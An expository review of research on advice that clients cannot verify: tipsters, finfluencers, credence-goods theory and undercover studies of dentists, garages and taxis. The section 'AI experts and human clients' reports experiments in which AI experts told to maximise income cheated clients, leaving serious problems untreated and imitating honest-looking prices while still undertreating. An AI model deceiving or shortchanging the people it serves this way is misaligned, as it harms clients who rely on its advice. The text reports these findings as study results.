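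Lars Dybwad, a Norwegian betting expert, objected publicly to the study. He accepted that some experts do no better than rolling dice, but said that others do much better and that the contest encouraged them to take risks they would not normally recommend. In response, Mentzoni, who had also worked on the earlier study, and Hanss tracked the 724 single bets that Dybwad recommended between January 2012 and June 2013 (*Oddstipping*, 2014). Someone who staked 100 kroner on each bet would have gained an average of 5.15 kroner per bet, whereas Norsk Tipping's margin implied an average loss of about 10 kroner. Dybwad did better than that expected loss in 16 of the 17 months with enough bets to count.

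His advantage over the expected loss is too large to put down to luck. But even after a year and a half of almost daily tips, a customer could not have been sure that following him was profitable, because the confidence interval for the average gain runs from a loss of 3.01 kroner to a gain of 13.30.

Dybwad's results count against the strong version of the sceptics' view, that no tipster who sells confidence is also skilled at predicting results. But they are little help in estimating how common skilled tipsters are, because Mentzoni and Hanss chose him for having criticised their method, and someone who publicly defends expert tips is likely to have had good results already. They also didn't examine whether his customers could have told him apart from the nine experts by reading what he wrote.

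### How bettors choose a tipster

Customers could look for people like Dybwad by checking the records that several websites publish. In 2019, Lopez-Gonzalez, Rius-Buitrago and colleagues held group interviews in Spain that included 28 sports bettors in treatment for gambling disorder, 18 of whom had used tipsters. Those 18 were about evenly divided on whether the tips had helped.

Only one of them described hiring a tipster from a verified list because he could check the betting record. Almost everyone else had followed a recommendation from a friend or colleague. Some took a high price as a sign of quality. Others remembered a tipster's expensive cars, or thought a job offer from a large bookmaker was the best proof of skill.

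A tipster's cars can be a misleading sign of skill at predicting. One man recalled a 22-year-old tipster who sent his subscribers videos of himself driving good cars. The man worked out that the tipster was earning 6,000 euros a month from subscribers like himself, who each paid 20 euros a month. Three hundred subscriptions will pay for a good car whether the tips win or lose, so the cars were evidence of how many people the tipster had persuaded. *Tipsters and Addiction in Spain* describes how some tipsters also charge bookmakers for bringing in new gamblers, which gives them another income that does not depend on good predictions.

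These were people whose gambling had gone badly wrong, recalling decisions they often regretted. More cautious bettors may choose tipsters more carefully. Many of these gamblers said they had bet more than their tipster advised, so they could hardly tell from their losses whether the advice was bad. The signs they described were mostly of wealth and reputation, and they said little about whether a tipster's reasoning had convinced them.

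### Financial influencers

The largest study of the question, *Finfluencers* (Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues, 2024), analysed 72 million posts on StockTwits and measured the skill of 29,475 people who wrote them. StockTwits is a social network for investors where anyone can post opinions about a company's stock and build a following.

Software from Bloomberg, the financial data company, had classified each post as positive, negative or neutral about a share. About 77% were neutral. For the rest, Kakhbod and colleagues compared the share's return over the next 20 trading days, roughly a month, with the return predicted from its exposure to general market risks. A return above that prediction counted in favour of someone who had been positive and against someone who had been negative. Each person's measured result is the average over all their posts, and the median was a loss of 0.37% a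 month.

The measured results reflect both skill and a lot of luck. The median standard error was 2.86 percentage points, so someone with no skill could easily show a gain or loss of 3% a month. But luck alone would give only about 5% of people a statistically significant result by the usual test, and 19.5% had one, so some of them must really have been good or bad.

To estimate how many, Kakhbod and colleagues used a mixture model, which treats the people on the site as a blend of several groups. They assumed that each measured result is the person's true skill plus luck, and used that person's standard error as the likely size of the luck. True skill can be positive, exactly zero or negative. They call people with negative skill "antiskilled", because their followers would do better to take the opposite advice. The positive and negative groups each have a moderate and an extreme subgroup.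 They then found the group sizes and averages that make the 29,475 measured results most probable. If no one had skill or antiskill, the results would spread around zero about as widely as the standard errors predict, so in the model, any further spread counts as skill or antiskill.

| Group | Share of people | Average true result per month |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled, extreme | 5.1% | +8.14% |
| Skilled, moderate | 23.5% | +1.49% |
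| Unskilled | 16.6% | 0 |
| Antiskilled, moderate | 45.5% | −1.19% |
| Antiskilled, extreme | 9.3% | −9.15% |

The paper reports that about 28% of the tipsters were skilled, 17% were unskilled and 55% were antiskilled, meaning worse than useless. A tipster picked at random was about twice as likely to be antiskilled as skilled.

The model can also be used with Bayes' rule to estimate the chance that a particular person is skilled. Suppose two people both show a gain of 3% a month, but the first has posted so consistently that the standard error is 1 percentage point, while the second's is 6. With the values in the table, the first is about 96% likely to be skilled. The second is only about 32% likely to be skilled, and about 49% likely to be antiskilled but lucky. A gain of 3% is therefore strong evidence of skill only if the standard error is small, and a follower who sees only the gains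 can't tell whether it is. Fewer than 3% of the people on the site were unambiguously skilled.

### Fewer followers for the skilled

Kakhbod and colleagues found that people with more followers were less likely to be skilled and more likely to be antiskilled. They had follower counts for 22,072 people, taken in February 2018 after the last of the posts. If followers recognised good advice, the skilled should have attracted more followers.

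Tipsters with ten times as many posts were also 3.3 percentage points less likely to be skilled. Those whose opinions were all positive were about 6 points less likely to be skilled than those whose opinions were all negative. The likelihood ratios for frequent posting and for optimism are both slightly below 1, so a careful client would treat them as weak evidence against an advisor. The antiskilled also tended to recommend shares that had just gone up, which is easy to argue for because the recent rise looks like support. The skilled more often argued against the recent trend.

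The clients in Berk and van Binsbergen's model would have noticed all this and discounted it. Real followers seem not to have done so, as the sceptics expect. Kakhbod and colleagues suggest that people prefer advisors who are active and who invest as they do themselves. But following someone on StockTwits is free, and some people may do it for entertainment without buying a share. A follower count therefore measures popularity and is only a rough guide to persuasiveness.

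Popularity is only a rough guide to the effect of an argument. Bloomberg's software scored whether a post was positive or negative, not whether it gave a good reason. The sports studies did not assess the reasons either. The website that supplied the Australian predictions published them with expert commentary on each match, but Riley and colleagues recorded only which team the tipster picked. None of these researchers gave different readers the same tips with strong or weak explanations, then measured how often readers accepted the tips that turned out right and the ones that turned out wrong. The tipster studies are good evidence that popularity is a poor guide to skill, but they don't show whether a reader who ignored popularity and studied the reasoning would have found the skilled minority.

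### Crowds and editors

Two groups of tipsters have done much better, and both count against the sceptics' view. Oddsportal is a website where amateurs post sports tips and compete in a ranking, with no prizes. Brown and Reade collected 1.79 million tips by 4,995 randomly chosen members. They tested the rule of betting on a result whenever at least two of these members had tipped on the event and a majority had predicted that result. The rule returned 1.3% on average over 68,339 bets, while betting on everything lost 2.3%. The profit is small, but it is about three and a half standard errors above zero, and few bettors or newspaper tipsters make any profit.

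The profit came from combining the tipsters' opinions, so it does not mean that most of them made money. When Brown and Reade also counted events with only one tip, the average return fell almost to zero. Agreement was informative because the members judged at least partly independently, as Goldman requires. Members could see earlier tips, and any who copied them would have made the majority less informative. The ranking may have discouraged copying, because a member gains little by repeating what the odds already imply.

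Brown and Reade also tried following only the members whose past returns were above the median for those who had tipped the same event. This returned 1.1%, no better than following the whole crowd. Following the more experienced members returned 0.8%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a client who checked records would have gained nothing by it. Past returns from a limited number of tips contain too much luck to be much help in finding a single good advisor.

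The other group writes for Seeking Alpha, a website that publishes articles about shares. Kakhbod and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Dim, who applied a mixture model to these articles and found that 56% of the writers could correctly predict returns. An earlier study by Chen and co-authors found that shares tended to do better after favourable articles. Seeking Alpha is curated, whereas anyone can post on StockTwits. Kakhbod and colleagues infer that more curated sites have more informative content, but they also mention a 2020 study by Goutte in which StockTwits users outperformed Seeking Alpha's writers.

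Supporters of the first view could point out that these are whole articles with room for a real argument, while StockTwits posts are short. Perhaps having to set out their reasons keeps weaker analysts away. But the sites also differ in who writes for them and in whether an editor can reject a piece. Dim's model also assumes that skill is normally distributed within each group, which Kakhbod and colleagues say would misclassify many of the people in their own data. So we can't attribute the gap between 56% and 28% to the articles' arguments alone. An editor who turns away bad analysts would raise the share of good advice on the site even if readers could not tell sound articles from unsound ones.

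## The view that incentives and liability matter more than the explanation: credence-goods theory

Economists who study credence goods ask whether prices and rules can protect clients who can't judge the advice they get. Such clients may still be able to work out what an advisor gains by giving that advice, and under some rules an advisor has no reason to give bad advice.

### A client, an expert and two treatments

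Most later work uses the model Dulleck and Kerschbamer set out in 2006. A client knows she has a problem, but not whether it is minor or serious. An expert can find out with a diagnosis that is always right. He can then supply a cheap treatment, which solves only a minor problem, or an expensive one, which solves both kinds.

The experts first post a price for each treatment. The client compares the prices and decides whether to visit an expert. The expert she visits diagnoses her problem, recommends a treatment, supplies one and charges for one. She gains the same amount from any treatment that is good enough.

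Two rules can limit what the expert does. Verifiability means the client can see which treatment he supplied, though not whether she needed it, so he can't supply the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Liability means he must solve her problem, so he can't give her the cheap treatment if the problem is serious. In the basic model, a client must also accept treatment from the expert who diagnosed her, because starting again with another would cost too much.

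### Why the recommendation carries no weight

A client who must accept the treatment makes her only decision before the expert says anything, so his recommendation can't affect what she does. Even if she could refuse, his recommendation would be uninformative if he earned more from the expensive treatment and nobody could check his diagnosis. He would tell every client that her problem was serious, whether or not it was, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 however well he explained the diagnosis.

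The client can learn more from the expert's prices. If a garage makes a profit of 300 dollars on a new engine and 50 on an adjustment, its customers should expect to hear that they need a new engine. If it makes 50 dollars on either job, it has no reason to mislead them. Customers can reason this way only if they know the garage's costs as well as its prices, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer admit is a very strong assumption.

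Incentives are often harder to read than this. If Dela Torre's lawyer charged by the hour, reopening the lawsuit would have brought him more work, which makes his advice against it more believable. But she was complaining about errors in the settlement, and if the settlement was his work, he also had a reason to deny them.

Hu and Lei (2023), in *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets*, study a case in which the expert's words do count. With some probability *m*, a monitor forces the expert to report his diagnosis truthfully, and the client can't tell whether this has happened. An unmonitored expert who earns more from the expensive treatment says "serious" whatever he has found. Clients with serious problems therefore always hear "serious", while those with minor problems hear it only when there is no monitoring:

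$$\text{likelihood ratio of "serious"} = \frac{1}{1-m}$$

The ratio is 2 if the monitor steps in half the time and 10 if it does so 90% of the time. But Hu and Lei conclude that more monitoring generally does not help clients while the expert controls the prices. In their model, once a client has good reason to believe the expert, he can raise his prices until she gains nothing from visiting him. The model has only one expert, however, and a competitor might undercut him.

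### Three markets in numbers

Researchers usually test the theory with the same set of numbers. Clients have a serious problem half the time. Solving a problem is worth 10 to the client, and an unsolved problem is worth nothing. The expensive treatment costs the expert 6 and the cheap one costs 2. A client who doesn't go to an expert gets 1.6. Four experts compete for four clients, and prices are whole numbers.

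With no rule, a selfish expert always supplies the cheap treatment and charges the higher of his two prices. If that price is *p*, the client expects

$$0.5 \times (10 - p) + 0.5 \times (0 - p) = 5 - p$$

This is more than 1.6 only if the price is 3 or less. An expert needs at least 3 to make a profit on a treatment that costs 2, so competition drives the price to 3. The expert earns 1 and the client expects to gain 2. Half the clients pay 3 and still have a serious problem.

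An expert might want to offer proper treatment for 7, which would cover his costs. But clients have no reason to believe him, because once they arrived he could supply the cheap treatment, charge 7 and make 5. An expert who planned to do this would make the same promise, so clients can't rely on it even when it is sincere.

Some of an expert's promises become believable when the client can verify which treatment the expert supplied. The expert must then charge for that treatment, so he prefers to supply the one with the higher markup (price minus cost). The table shows what a client can infer from three price lists.

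| Price of cheap and expensive treatment | Markups | What the expert supplies | What the client expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 6 | 1 and 0 | Always the cheap one | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| 2 and 7 | 0 and 1 | Always the expensive one | 10 − 7 = 3 |
| 3 and 7 | 1 and 1 | The one she needs | 10 − 5 = 5 |

An expert who charges 3 and 7 attracts all the clients, so the others have to do the same. This equal-markup result also holds without competition. Honest treatment creates an average gain of 6 per client, because it is worth 10 and costs 4 on average. Always supplying the expensive treatment creates a gain of only 4, and always supplying the cheap one a gain of 3. An expert with no competitors can keep nearly all of the gain by raising his prices, so he wants it to be as large as possible. He therefore chooses equal markups, because only they convince clients that he will treat them properly.

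Dulleck and Kerschbamer see signs of equal markups in garages that set a standard time for each job and charge the same hourly rate for all of them. They also mention travel agents, whose margins are similar on everything they sell. But equal markups only remove the expert's reason to cheat and don't give him a reason to be honest, so the result depends on assuming that he gives the right treatment when he earns the same either way.

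Under liability, the expert has to solve the problem, but he can still charge whichever of his prices he likes, so he always charges the higher one, which becomes a flat fee. At a fee of 5, he loses 1 on each serious problem and makes 3 on each minor one, for an average profit of 1. The client pays 5 for a guaranteed solution worth 10, so she expects to gain 5, the same as with an honest expert under verifiability.

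A liable expert therefore bills every client as if the problem were serious. His stated diagnosis is no evidence of how serious the problem is, but the client is as well off as if he had told the truth.

A monthly chatbot subscription is also a flat fee, but without liability the company receives the same fee whether an answer is right or wrong, and it keeps more of the money when the answer costs less to produce. Losing subscribers would penalize the company only for the wrong answers that subscribers notice.

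Either rule works only if someone can check the facts. Kerschbamer and Sutter point out that a patient knows whether her headache has gone, but a court can hardly verify this. A repaired car may also break down a few weeks later for an unrelated reason. Verifiability has similar limits, since a patient can't tell whether an infusion contains the drug on her bill.

### What people did in the laboratory

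Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested these predictions in 2011 with 936 participants, who played buyers and sellers for real money. In half of the sessions there was no competition, and a computer paired each buyer with a random seller in each of 16 rounds. Under either rule, the theory predicts that every pair will trade. With no rule and no competition to keep prices down, it predicts no trade at all. Kerschbamer and Sutter report these results:

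| | Liability | Verifiability | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible trades that took place | 82% | 50% | 45% |
| Share of the possible gains from trade achieved | 84% | 16% | 18% |

Liability worked roughly as predicted. Verifiability was hardly better than having no rule, even though the two rules should have been equally good.

To find the reason, the researchers ran a follow-up experiment with 128 participants. Fewer than a quarter behaved selfishly in the way the theory assumes. Some cared about the buyer's earnings, which explains why the market without rules did better than predicted. Others were envious or spiteful, and equal markups don't restrain such sellers. For example, at prices of 3 and 7, a seller earns 1 from either treatment, but supplying the expensive one to a buyer with a minor problem cuts the buyer's gain from 7 to 3. Liability is more robust because even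 a spiteful seller has to solve the buyer's problem.

Most participants were students, who may not behave like real experts. In a later study, 96 car mechanics played the sellers. Liability again improved the results, and verifiability again had no noticeable effect. At first the mechanics overtreated more than the students did, but the difference shrank over later rounds.

In the other half of the 2011 sessions, buyers could choose among four sellers. When no rule applied, competition lowered the average price of the expensive treatment from 7.3 to 5.7 and raised trade from 45% to 73%. But sellers left serious problems untreated 73% of the time instead of 53%, which cancelled out the benefit of more trade. A client who shops around for a cheap advisor may therefore pay less but get worse advice.

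Verifiability did help when sellers competed. In those sessions, the share of possible gains achieved rose from 13% to 34% and undertreatment fell from 73% to 53%, according to the 2011 figures given in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026). These results still fall short of the theory, which predicts 100% of possible gains and no undertreatment.

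Reputation had a weaker effect. Without competition or rules, sellers overcharged 62% of the time when buyers could recognise sellers they had met before, and 88% of the time when they could not. Under either liability or verifiability, recognition made no difference to overcharging. Kerschbamer and Sutter conclude that reputation is at best an imperfect substitute for rules.

### AI experts and human clients

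Erlei's simulated experts, which cheated their clients even though they knew every diagnosis, were instances of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Erlei also instructed the same model to earn as much as possible for a human owner, had it deal with human clients, and compared it with people who played the expert themselves. The table gives the average income of groups of four clients and four experts.

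| | Human experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| No rule: share of maximum income | 61% | 37% |
| No rule: clients' income / experts' income | 7.4 / 3.2 | 3.6 / 5.2 |
| Verifiability: share of maximum income | 65% | 39% |
| Verifiability: clients' income / experts' income | 8.6 / 3.2 | 5.2 / 4.1 |
| Liability: share of maximum income | 84% | 84% |
| Liability: clients' income / experts' income | 10.1 / 5.2 | 7.6 / 12.4 |

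A market with no trade would reach about 27% of the maximum, because clients who stay away still receive 1.6 each. The AI experts did only slightly better unless they were liable.

Without liability, human experts did better than AI mainly because most of them were honest. Only 15–20% of their decisions involved overcharging, although they played anonymously and never met the same client again. About 30% of them planned to cheat at least one client. Clients seem to have expected the difference. With no rule, 66% visited a human expert, but only 44–50% visited an AI. With liability, about 78% visited, whether the expert was a human or an AI.

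Liability made the AI market as efficient as the human one, but the gains were divided differently. Liability guaranteed a good result but not a good price. The AI charged 8 instead of the 5 that competition should have produced, so most of the income went to the AI's owners.

When Erlei gave the AI 300 records of what people had done in the human market, it charged 4 and 8 under verifiability, equal markups of 2. Clients visited it as often as they visited human experts. It gave all of them the cheap treatment, even those with serious problems, although the expensive treatment would have earned it just as much. The theory treats equal markups as a sign that an expert can be trusted, but the AI had copied the prices that honest people tend to charge without treating clients honestly. The sign was therefore as easy to imitate as a fluent explanation.

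### Disclosing an AI's objective

Erlei also let human experts leave their decisions to the AI, and most did. In one version, the experts could choose the AI's objective. The two most popular choices were to maximise the expert's own income and to maximise the combined income of expert and client. About 20% chose an AI instructed to aim only for fairness between them.

Some clients could see the AI's objective and others could not. With no rule in force, showing clients the objective raised the share who visited an expert from 66% to 80%, and the market's income from 52% to 74% of the maximum. The share of clients who chose a self-interested AI, which charged less, fell from 53% to 11% when they could see the objective, and the share who chose an AI that maximised combined income rose from 20% to 58%.

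Those clients chose sensibly. The self-interested AI charged 5 and always supplied the cheap treatment, so a client could expect to gain nothing from it. The AI that maximised combined income charged up to 8 but solved the problem, leaving the client at least 2.

Disclosure does not help every expert. When all the AIs were self-interested and clients could see this, fewer clients came (56% instead of 70%). Experts earned the most, 1.9 each on average, when their AI was self-interested and clients didn't know. They therefore have a reason to hide the AI's objective unless a rule requires disclosure.

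These gains may be hard to reproduce outside the laboratory. The clients could rely on the stated objective because the experimenter had written it into the AI's instructions. Users can't check a company's claim that its chatbot puts them first, and Erlei suggests that such claims may need regulation to be credible. The experts also chose their objectives without knowing that clients might see them. If they had known, some selfish experts might have chosen an objective that appealed more to clients, which would have helped clients only if the AI acted on it.

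### When the clients are AI agents too

A client might also leave the choice of advisor to an AI agent. Erlei and Meub simulated this with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in every role. In single-round markets, liability again brought in all the clients. Without liability, most markets failed, and the clients who did come didn't choose as the theory predicts.

Under verifiability, for example, experts instructed to maximise their own income charged 5 and 9 on average. The markups are equal, so a client who trusted these experts could expect a gain of 3, more than the 1.6 from staying away, yet no clients came. Experts with no stated objective charged 4 and 7, which made the cheap treatment more profitable. A client who saw this would expect a gain of only 1, but every client came, and the experts intended to cheat them. The client agents responded to how high the prices were and ignored what the prices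 implied about the expert's incentives.

Erlei and Meub then ran markets of 16 rounds, in some of which clients could recognise the experts they had used before. In theory, this doesn't change how experts behave. An expert has no reason to protect his reputation in the last round, so clients expect him to cheat in that round whatever he did earlier. He therefore has no reason to be honest in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

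In practice, being able to recognise experts helped clients in some markets and hurt them in others. With no rule and no stated objective, the four clients together earned 184 dollars when they could recognise experts and 103 dollars when they could not. With self-interested experts, the clients earned 55 dollars when they could recognise them and 160 dollars when they could not. They would have earned 102 dollars by staying away for all 16 rounds. Clients kept returning to experts who had failed them as long as prices were low.

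Verifiability was no more reliable. It reduced the share of possible gains achieved from 47% to 9% in the markets where experts had no stated objective and clients could not recognise them.

The objective in the prompt made the largest difference. Self-interested experts left almost every serious problem untreated. Experts told to care about fairness or combined income left serious problems untreated only about 2–6% of the time, even with no rule. However, those that maximised combined income charged so little that they lost money, which a real business could not sustain. The simulations cover one model and only 15 long markets for each set of conditions, so they are weak evidence about other AI systems. They do show that a client whose agent looks mainly at the price cannot rely on reputation or visible treatments for protection.

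### When the expert can be wrong

In all of these markets, the expert knows what is wrong with the client, so every failure to solve a serious problem is deliberate. The theory therefore explains dishonest advice better than mistaken advice. To cover mistakes, it has to allow for experts who misdiagnose the problem.

*Diagnostic Uncertainty and Insurance Coverage in Credence Goods Markets* (Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues, 2023) models a diagnosis that is correct only with a certain probability, called its precision. The client can see which treatment she gets, and if the expert gives her the cheap one and it fails, he must pay her compensation. Equal markups then no longer lead a selfish expert to treat clients properly. He earns the same markup on either treatment, but only the cheap one can fail and require compensation, so he always sells the expensive one.

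The same researchers tested the model in the laboratory, and their numbers show how to fix it. In their experiment (Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues, 2023, *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets. An experiment*), 40% of clients have a serious problem. The cheap treatment costs the expert 20 and sells for 60, the expensive one costs him 60, and compensation is 50. Suppose his diagnosis is right 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a client diagnosed with a minor problem still has a 22% chance of a serious one, and a client diagnosed with a serious problem has a 61% chance of having one. The table shows the expert's expected profit at two prices for the expensive treatment, excluding the cost of the diagnosis.

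| | Expensive treatment sells for 100 (equal markups) | Expensive treatment sells for 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap treatment after a "minor" diagnosis | 28.9 | 28.9 |
| Cheap treatment after a "serious" diagnosis | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Expensive treatment after either diagnosis | 40 | 20 |

At a price of 100, the expert earns more from the expensive treatment whatever he finds, so his diagnosis doesn't affect which treatment he provides. At 80, he earns more by following the diagnosis. The solution is therefore to discourage overtreatment by paying him a larger markup on the cheap treatment, and to discourage undertreatment by making him pay compensation when that treatment fails.

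The experiment had 576 participants and broadly supported the model. Experts followed their diagnosis 76.8% of the time when it was always right and 70.4% of the time when it was 70% accurate. With accuracy fixed at these levels, a price of 80 made them about 12 percentage points more likely to follow it than equal markups did. A price of 120, which made the expensive treatment more profitable, lowered the figure by about 7 or 8 points. Some experts who ignored a "minor" diagnosis may have wanted to avoid the risk of leaving a client untreated, rather than acting out of greed.

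In another part of the experiment, experts could pay for a more precise diagnosis, much as a company decides how much to spend on making its AI's answers accurate. A perfect diagnosis cost 10, and buying one would have produced the largest total gain. Only 14% of choices were for a perfect diagnosis, and 18% were for no diagnosis. The most common choice was a precision of 80%, which cost 3.6.

A selfish expert would stop at 80% precision because going to 100% would lose him money. When the expensive treatment sells for 80, the extra precision costs him 6.4. It saves him 4 in compensation on average and earns him 0.8 from selling more of the profitable cheap treatment. But for client and expert together, it avoids mistakes that cost 13.6 on average. The expert saves less than that because he pays only 50 of the 150 that an untreated serious problem costs the client. An advisor who bears a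 small part of the loss from wrong answers will spend too little on avoiding them, even if every answer is honest.

Competition can weaken the incentive further. *Experts vs. Discounters* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2007) considers experts who compete with discounters that sell treatments without a diagnosis. The experts' diagnostic effort is costly, and clients can't observe it. A client can get the expert's advice and then buy the treatment from a discounter, so the expert may not recover the cost of a careful diagnosis.

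Even the repaired theory leaves out how often an AI advisor is right, which its client needs to know. Participants in the experiment with fixed precision knew how often the diagnosis was right. A chatbot's user usually doesn't know this for her kind of question, and the company's incentives give her only a rough idea. A company that pays for its mistakes has a reason to improve its answers, but it can also protect itself by making them more cautious. A chatbot that sends everyone with a headache to a doctor will rarely miss a serious illness, even if it is bad at diagnosis.

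## Whether competent advisors give honest advice: field studies of overtreatment

A sound explanation may show that an advisor is competent, but a competent advisor can know the right answer and still recommend something else. If many do, clients need more than evidence of competence before they act on advice. Economists who stress incentives expect competent advisors to give wrong advice wherever it pays better.

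Researchers test whether competent advisors give honest advice by sending them undercover clients. The researchers prepare a problem whose solution they already know, such as a car with a loose cable. A client then takes the problem to many experts, tells each the same story, and records what they recommend and charge.

A wrong recommendation can come from dishonesty, incompetence, or disagreement among professionals about what the problem needs. To separate these causes, researchers change one detail of the customer's story, such as who will pay, but keep the problem the same. A mechanic's skill doesn't depend on who is paying, so if the recommendation changes, incompetence can't be the whole explanation.

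### One patient and 180 dentists

In *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017) sent one man to 180 randomly chosen dentists in the canton of Zurich. He took the same X-ray to every appointment and asked for a check-up. He had slight decay between two teeth, but it had not gone deeper than the enamel. Swiss guidelines advise against filling such a tooth, and four dentists who helped with the study agreed independently that he should keep brushing and have the decay checked in a year.

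Fifty of the 180 dentists (28%) recommended at least one filling. They proposed one to six fillings each, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs (about 550 dollars), and between them listed 13 different teeth in their cost estimates.

On these figures, if dentists always recommend a filling to patients who need one, a recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.28, or about 3.6. A patient who thought she had a 30% chance of needing a filling should raise that to about 60% when a dentist recommends one. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that she would save money on average by paying 93 francs for a second dentist's opinion, as long as her initial chance was below 47%. Their calculation assumes that the second dentist is no more likely to be wrong because the first one was.

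Dentists with free time recommended more unnecessary fillings. Those who recommended one could offer an appointment within 6.2 working days on average, compared with 9.8 days for the others. Each extra day of waiting lowered the chance of an unnecessary recommendation by about one percentage point. A dentist with a full diary would have to turn away other paid work to do the filling. Dentists who owned their practice, and so kept the profit, were about 16 percentage points more likely to recommend a filling than those who did not, though this result is only weakly significant.

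An informative website, one part of the dentists' display of expertise, did not help patients tell which dentists would recommend unnecessary fillings. Of the dentists who recommended them, 74% had such a website, compared with 63% of the other dentists. Having one gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.85 in favor of sound advice, and the difference could be due to chance.

### Expensive clothes and a second opinion

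The researchers also varied how rich the patient looked. On half of the visits he wore a good suit and an expensive watch and said he was a translator at a bank. On the other half he wore cheap clothes and said he was a student doing an internship. Dentists recommended fewer fillings when he looked richer, the opposite of what we would expect if they charged what they thought a patient could afford. When he didn't mention getting another opinion, 20% of dentists recommended a filling if he looked richer and 38% if he looked poorer.

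On half of the visits with each set of clothes, he mentioned that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where dentists give free advice and was waiting for an answer. Dentists recommended unnecessary treatment on 27% of these visits, whichever clothes he wore, compared with 29% of the other visits, which is not a significant difference. They billed him for unnecessary diagnostic services on 18 of these visits and 9 of the others, a weakly significant difference.

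Gottschalk and colleagues describe a study by Currie and co-authors in which informed patients did better. Students went to doctors in Chinese hospitals and complained of flu-like symptoms. When the students showed they knew antibiotics were inappropriate for flu, the share who got a prescription for them fell from 64% to 39%. These students knew a simple rule that applies to everyone with flu, whereas the dental patient had only a promise of advice about his own teeth. A dentist may have expected to be able to justify a filling whatever advice the patient got from the website.

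It is hard to say how many of the 50 dentists were dishonest. The four dentists who helped with the study thought the case left hardly any room for error. But the patient also had two even slighter spots of decay and a harmless shadow under an old filling. Dentists could disagree in good faith about a few of his teeth because of these, but thirteen teeth are too many to explain this way.

Mistakes would explain why the website made little difference, since a dentist who believes his own diagnosis has no reason to change it. They could also explain the short waiting times, if bad dentists have fewer patients. Mistakes don't explain why the clothes mattered, but caution on the dentists' part might. One of the four dentists suggested that colleagues might fill a tooth early if they doubted that a poorer patient would return for check-ups. Gottschalk and colleagues accept that mistakes may account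 for some of their results.

### Garages that missed the fault

The economist Henry Schneider loosened the battery cable of his used Subaru, drained some of the coolant and took the car to 40 garages, saying it sometimes failed to start. Only 27 of them told him about the cable and 11 about the coolant, according to the blog post *Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012). His full study covers 91 visits. Kerschbamer and Sutter report that garages made completely unnecessary repairs in about 30% of these visits and missed at least one of the planted faults in about 80%.

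A garage can charge for topping up low coolant and gains nothing by overlooking it, so the most likely cause of the oversight is carelessness or lack of skill. Unnecessary repairs make a garage money, but they may also start with a mistake. A mechanic who hasn't noticed the loose cable may honestly believe the car needs a new starter motor.

Schneider also tested whether the prospect of future business improved the service. He told some garages that he was about to move away, and had moving boxes in the car to support the story. He told others that he lived nearby and wanted a regular mechanic. The garages that expected to see him again charged less for the diagnosis ($38 instead of $60), but their diagnoses and repairs were no better. A low fee may attract customers because they can compare fees, but they can't tell whether a diagnosis was careful.

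*What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?* (Rasch and Waibel, 2015) analyses similar tests by the German automobile club ADAC. The club planted five faults in each car, all on the carmakers' inspection lists, and the 134 garages found an average of 4.2. The six garages that billed for repairs they had not done found an average of 3.0, compared with 4.3 for the rest.

The garages that found more faults also sent more accurate bills, which gives some support to the view that evidence of competence is enough. But six garages are very few. Rasch and Waibel also could not tell deliberate overcharging from billing mistakes, and a garage that inspects cars carelessly may also bill carelessly.

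### The same fault and a different payer

For a study published in 2016, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter chose a fault that any competent technician should recognise. They bought identical refurbished computers and tampered with one of the two memory modules in each, so that the computer would not start and showed a specific error message. Undercover customers took the computers to 61 repair shops, about a quarter of those in Austria. Some customers asked only for a bill, while others said they needed the bill for their insurance.

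The average bill was 70 euros without insurance and 129 euros with it, an increase of more than 80%. According to Kerschbamer and Sutter, about two thirds of the increase came from charges for working time. The shops billed insured customers for about half an hour more, although the whole repair takes 10 to 15 minutes. The rest came from unnecessary repairs, which the researchers found only when the customer had mentioned insurance.

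The researchers decided at random which shops would hear about the insurance, so the two groups should have been equally competent. Incompetence therefore can't explain the difference in price, though it may explain why three shops said the computer could not be repaired. Perhaps some technicians thought an insured customer would want a more thorough job. Kerschbamer and Sutter doubt that extra testing added to the hours billed, because most shops charge by the half hour and a technician could replace the module and run some tests in the first half hour. The researchers also asked 15 repair shops why insured customers pay more. Most chose the answer that these customers worry less about the cost because someone else is paying.

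A 2014 experiment by Lu in Chinese hospitals distinguishes dishonesty from generosity more directly. Doctors who expected a share of the patient's drug spending wrote prescriptions that were 43% more expensive for insured patients than for uninsured ones. Doctors who were told the patient would buy the drugs elsewhere prescribed the same way regardless of insurance. If doctors had only wanted better drugs for patients who could afford them, both groups should have written more expensive prescriptions for the insured.

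### Taxi rides in Athens

Almost any taxi driver can find the way to a hotel, and a detour doesn't make the passenger safer. Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011) therefore argue in *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* that incompetence and excessive caution are practically ruled out as explanations for detours. Schneider, by contrast, had acknowledged that he could not rule out incompetence in garages.

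Three men took taxis from the same stand to the same destination, a minute or two apart, and carried hidden GPS devices that recorded the route. The first gave the destination in Greek. The second also spoke Greek, but asked whether the driver knew the place and said he did not know the city. The third said the same thing in English.

Over 348 rides, drivers took longer detours with the two passengers who said they did not know the city than with the first passenger. Not knowing the route would have affected all three passengers, so it does not explain the difference. Drivers overcharged the English speaker on 23% of rides and the Greek speakers on 6%, presumably because a foreigner is less likely to know the national tariff. Overcharging raised the fare by about 25%, or roughly 3 euros, while the detours added less than 1 euro on average.

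This is the clearest evidence of dishonesty in any of these studies, but drivers still charged the English speaker correctly on 77% of rides. They did so even though they could expect never to see him again and would have kept the extra money.

The passengers also varied how rich they looked. In the 2011 version of the study, based on 174 rides, drivers seemed to defraud well-dressed passengers more. The effect had disappeared in the version published as *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013). The effect of the patient's clothes in the Zurich dentist study may not last either, because it comes from only 90 visits, with 17 unnecessary recommendations to the poorer-looking patient and 9 to the richer-looking one.

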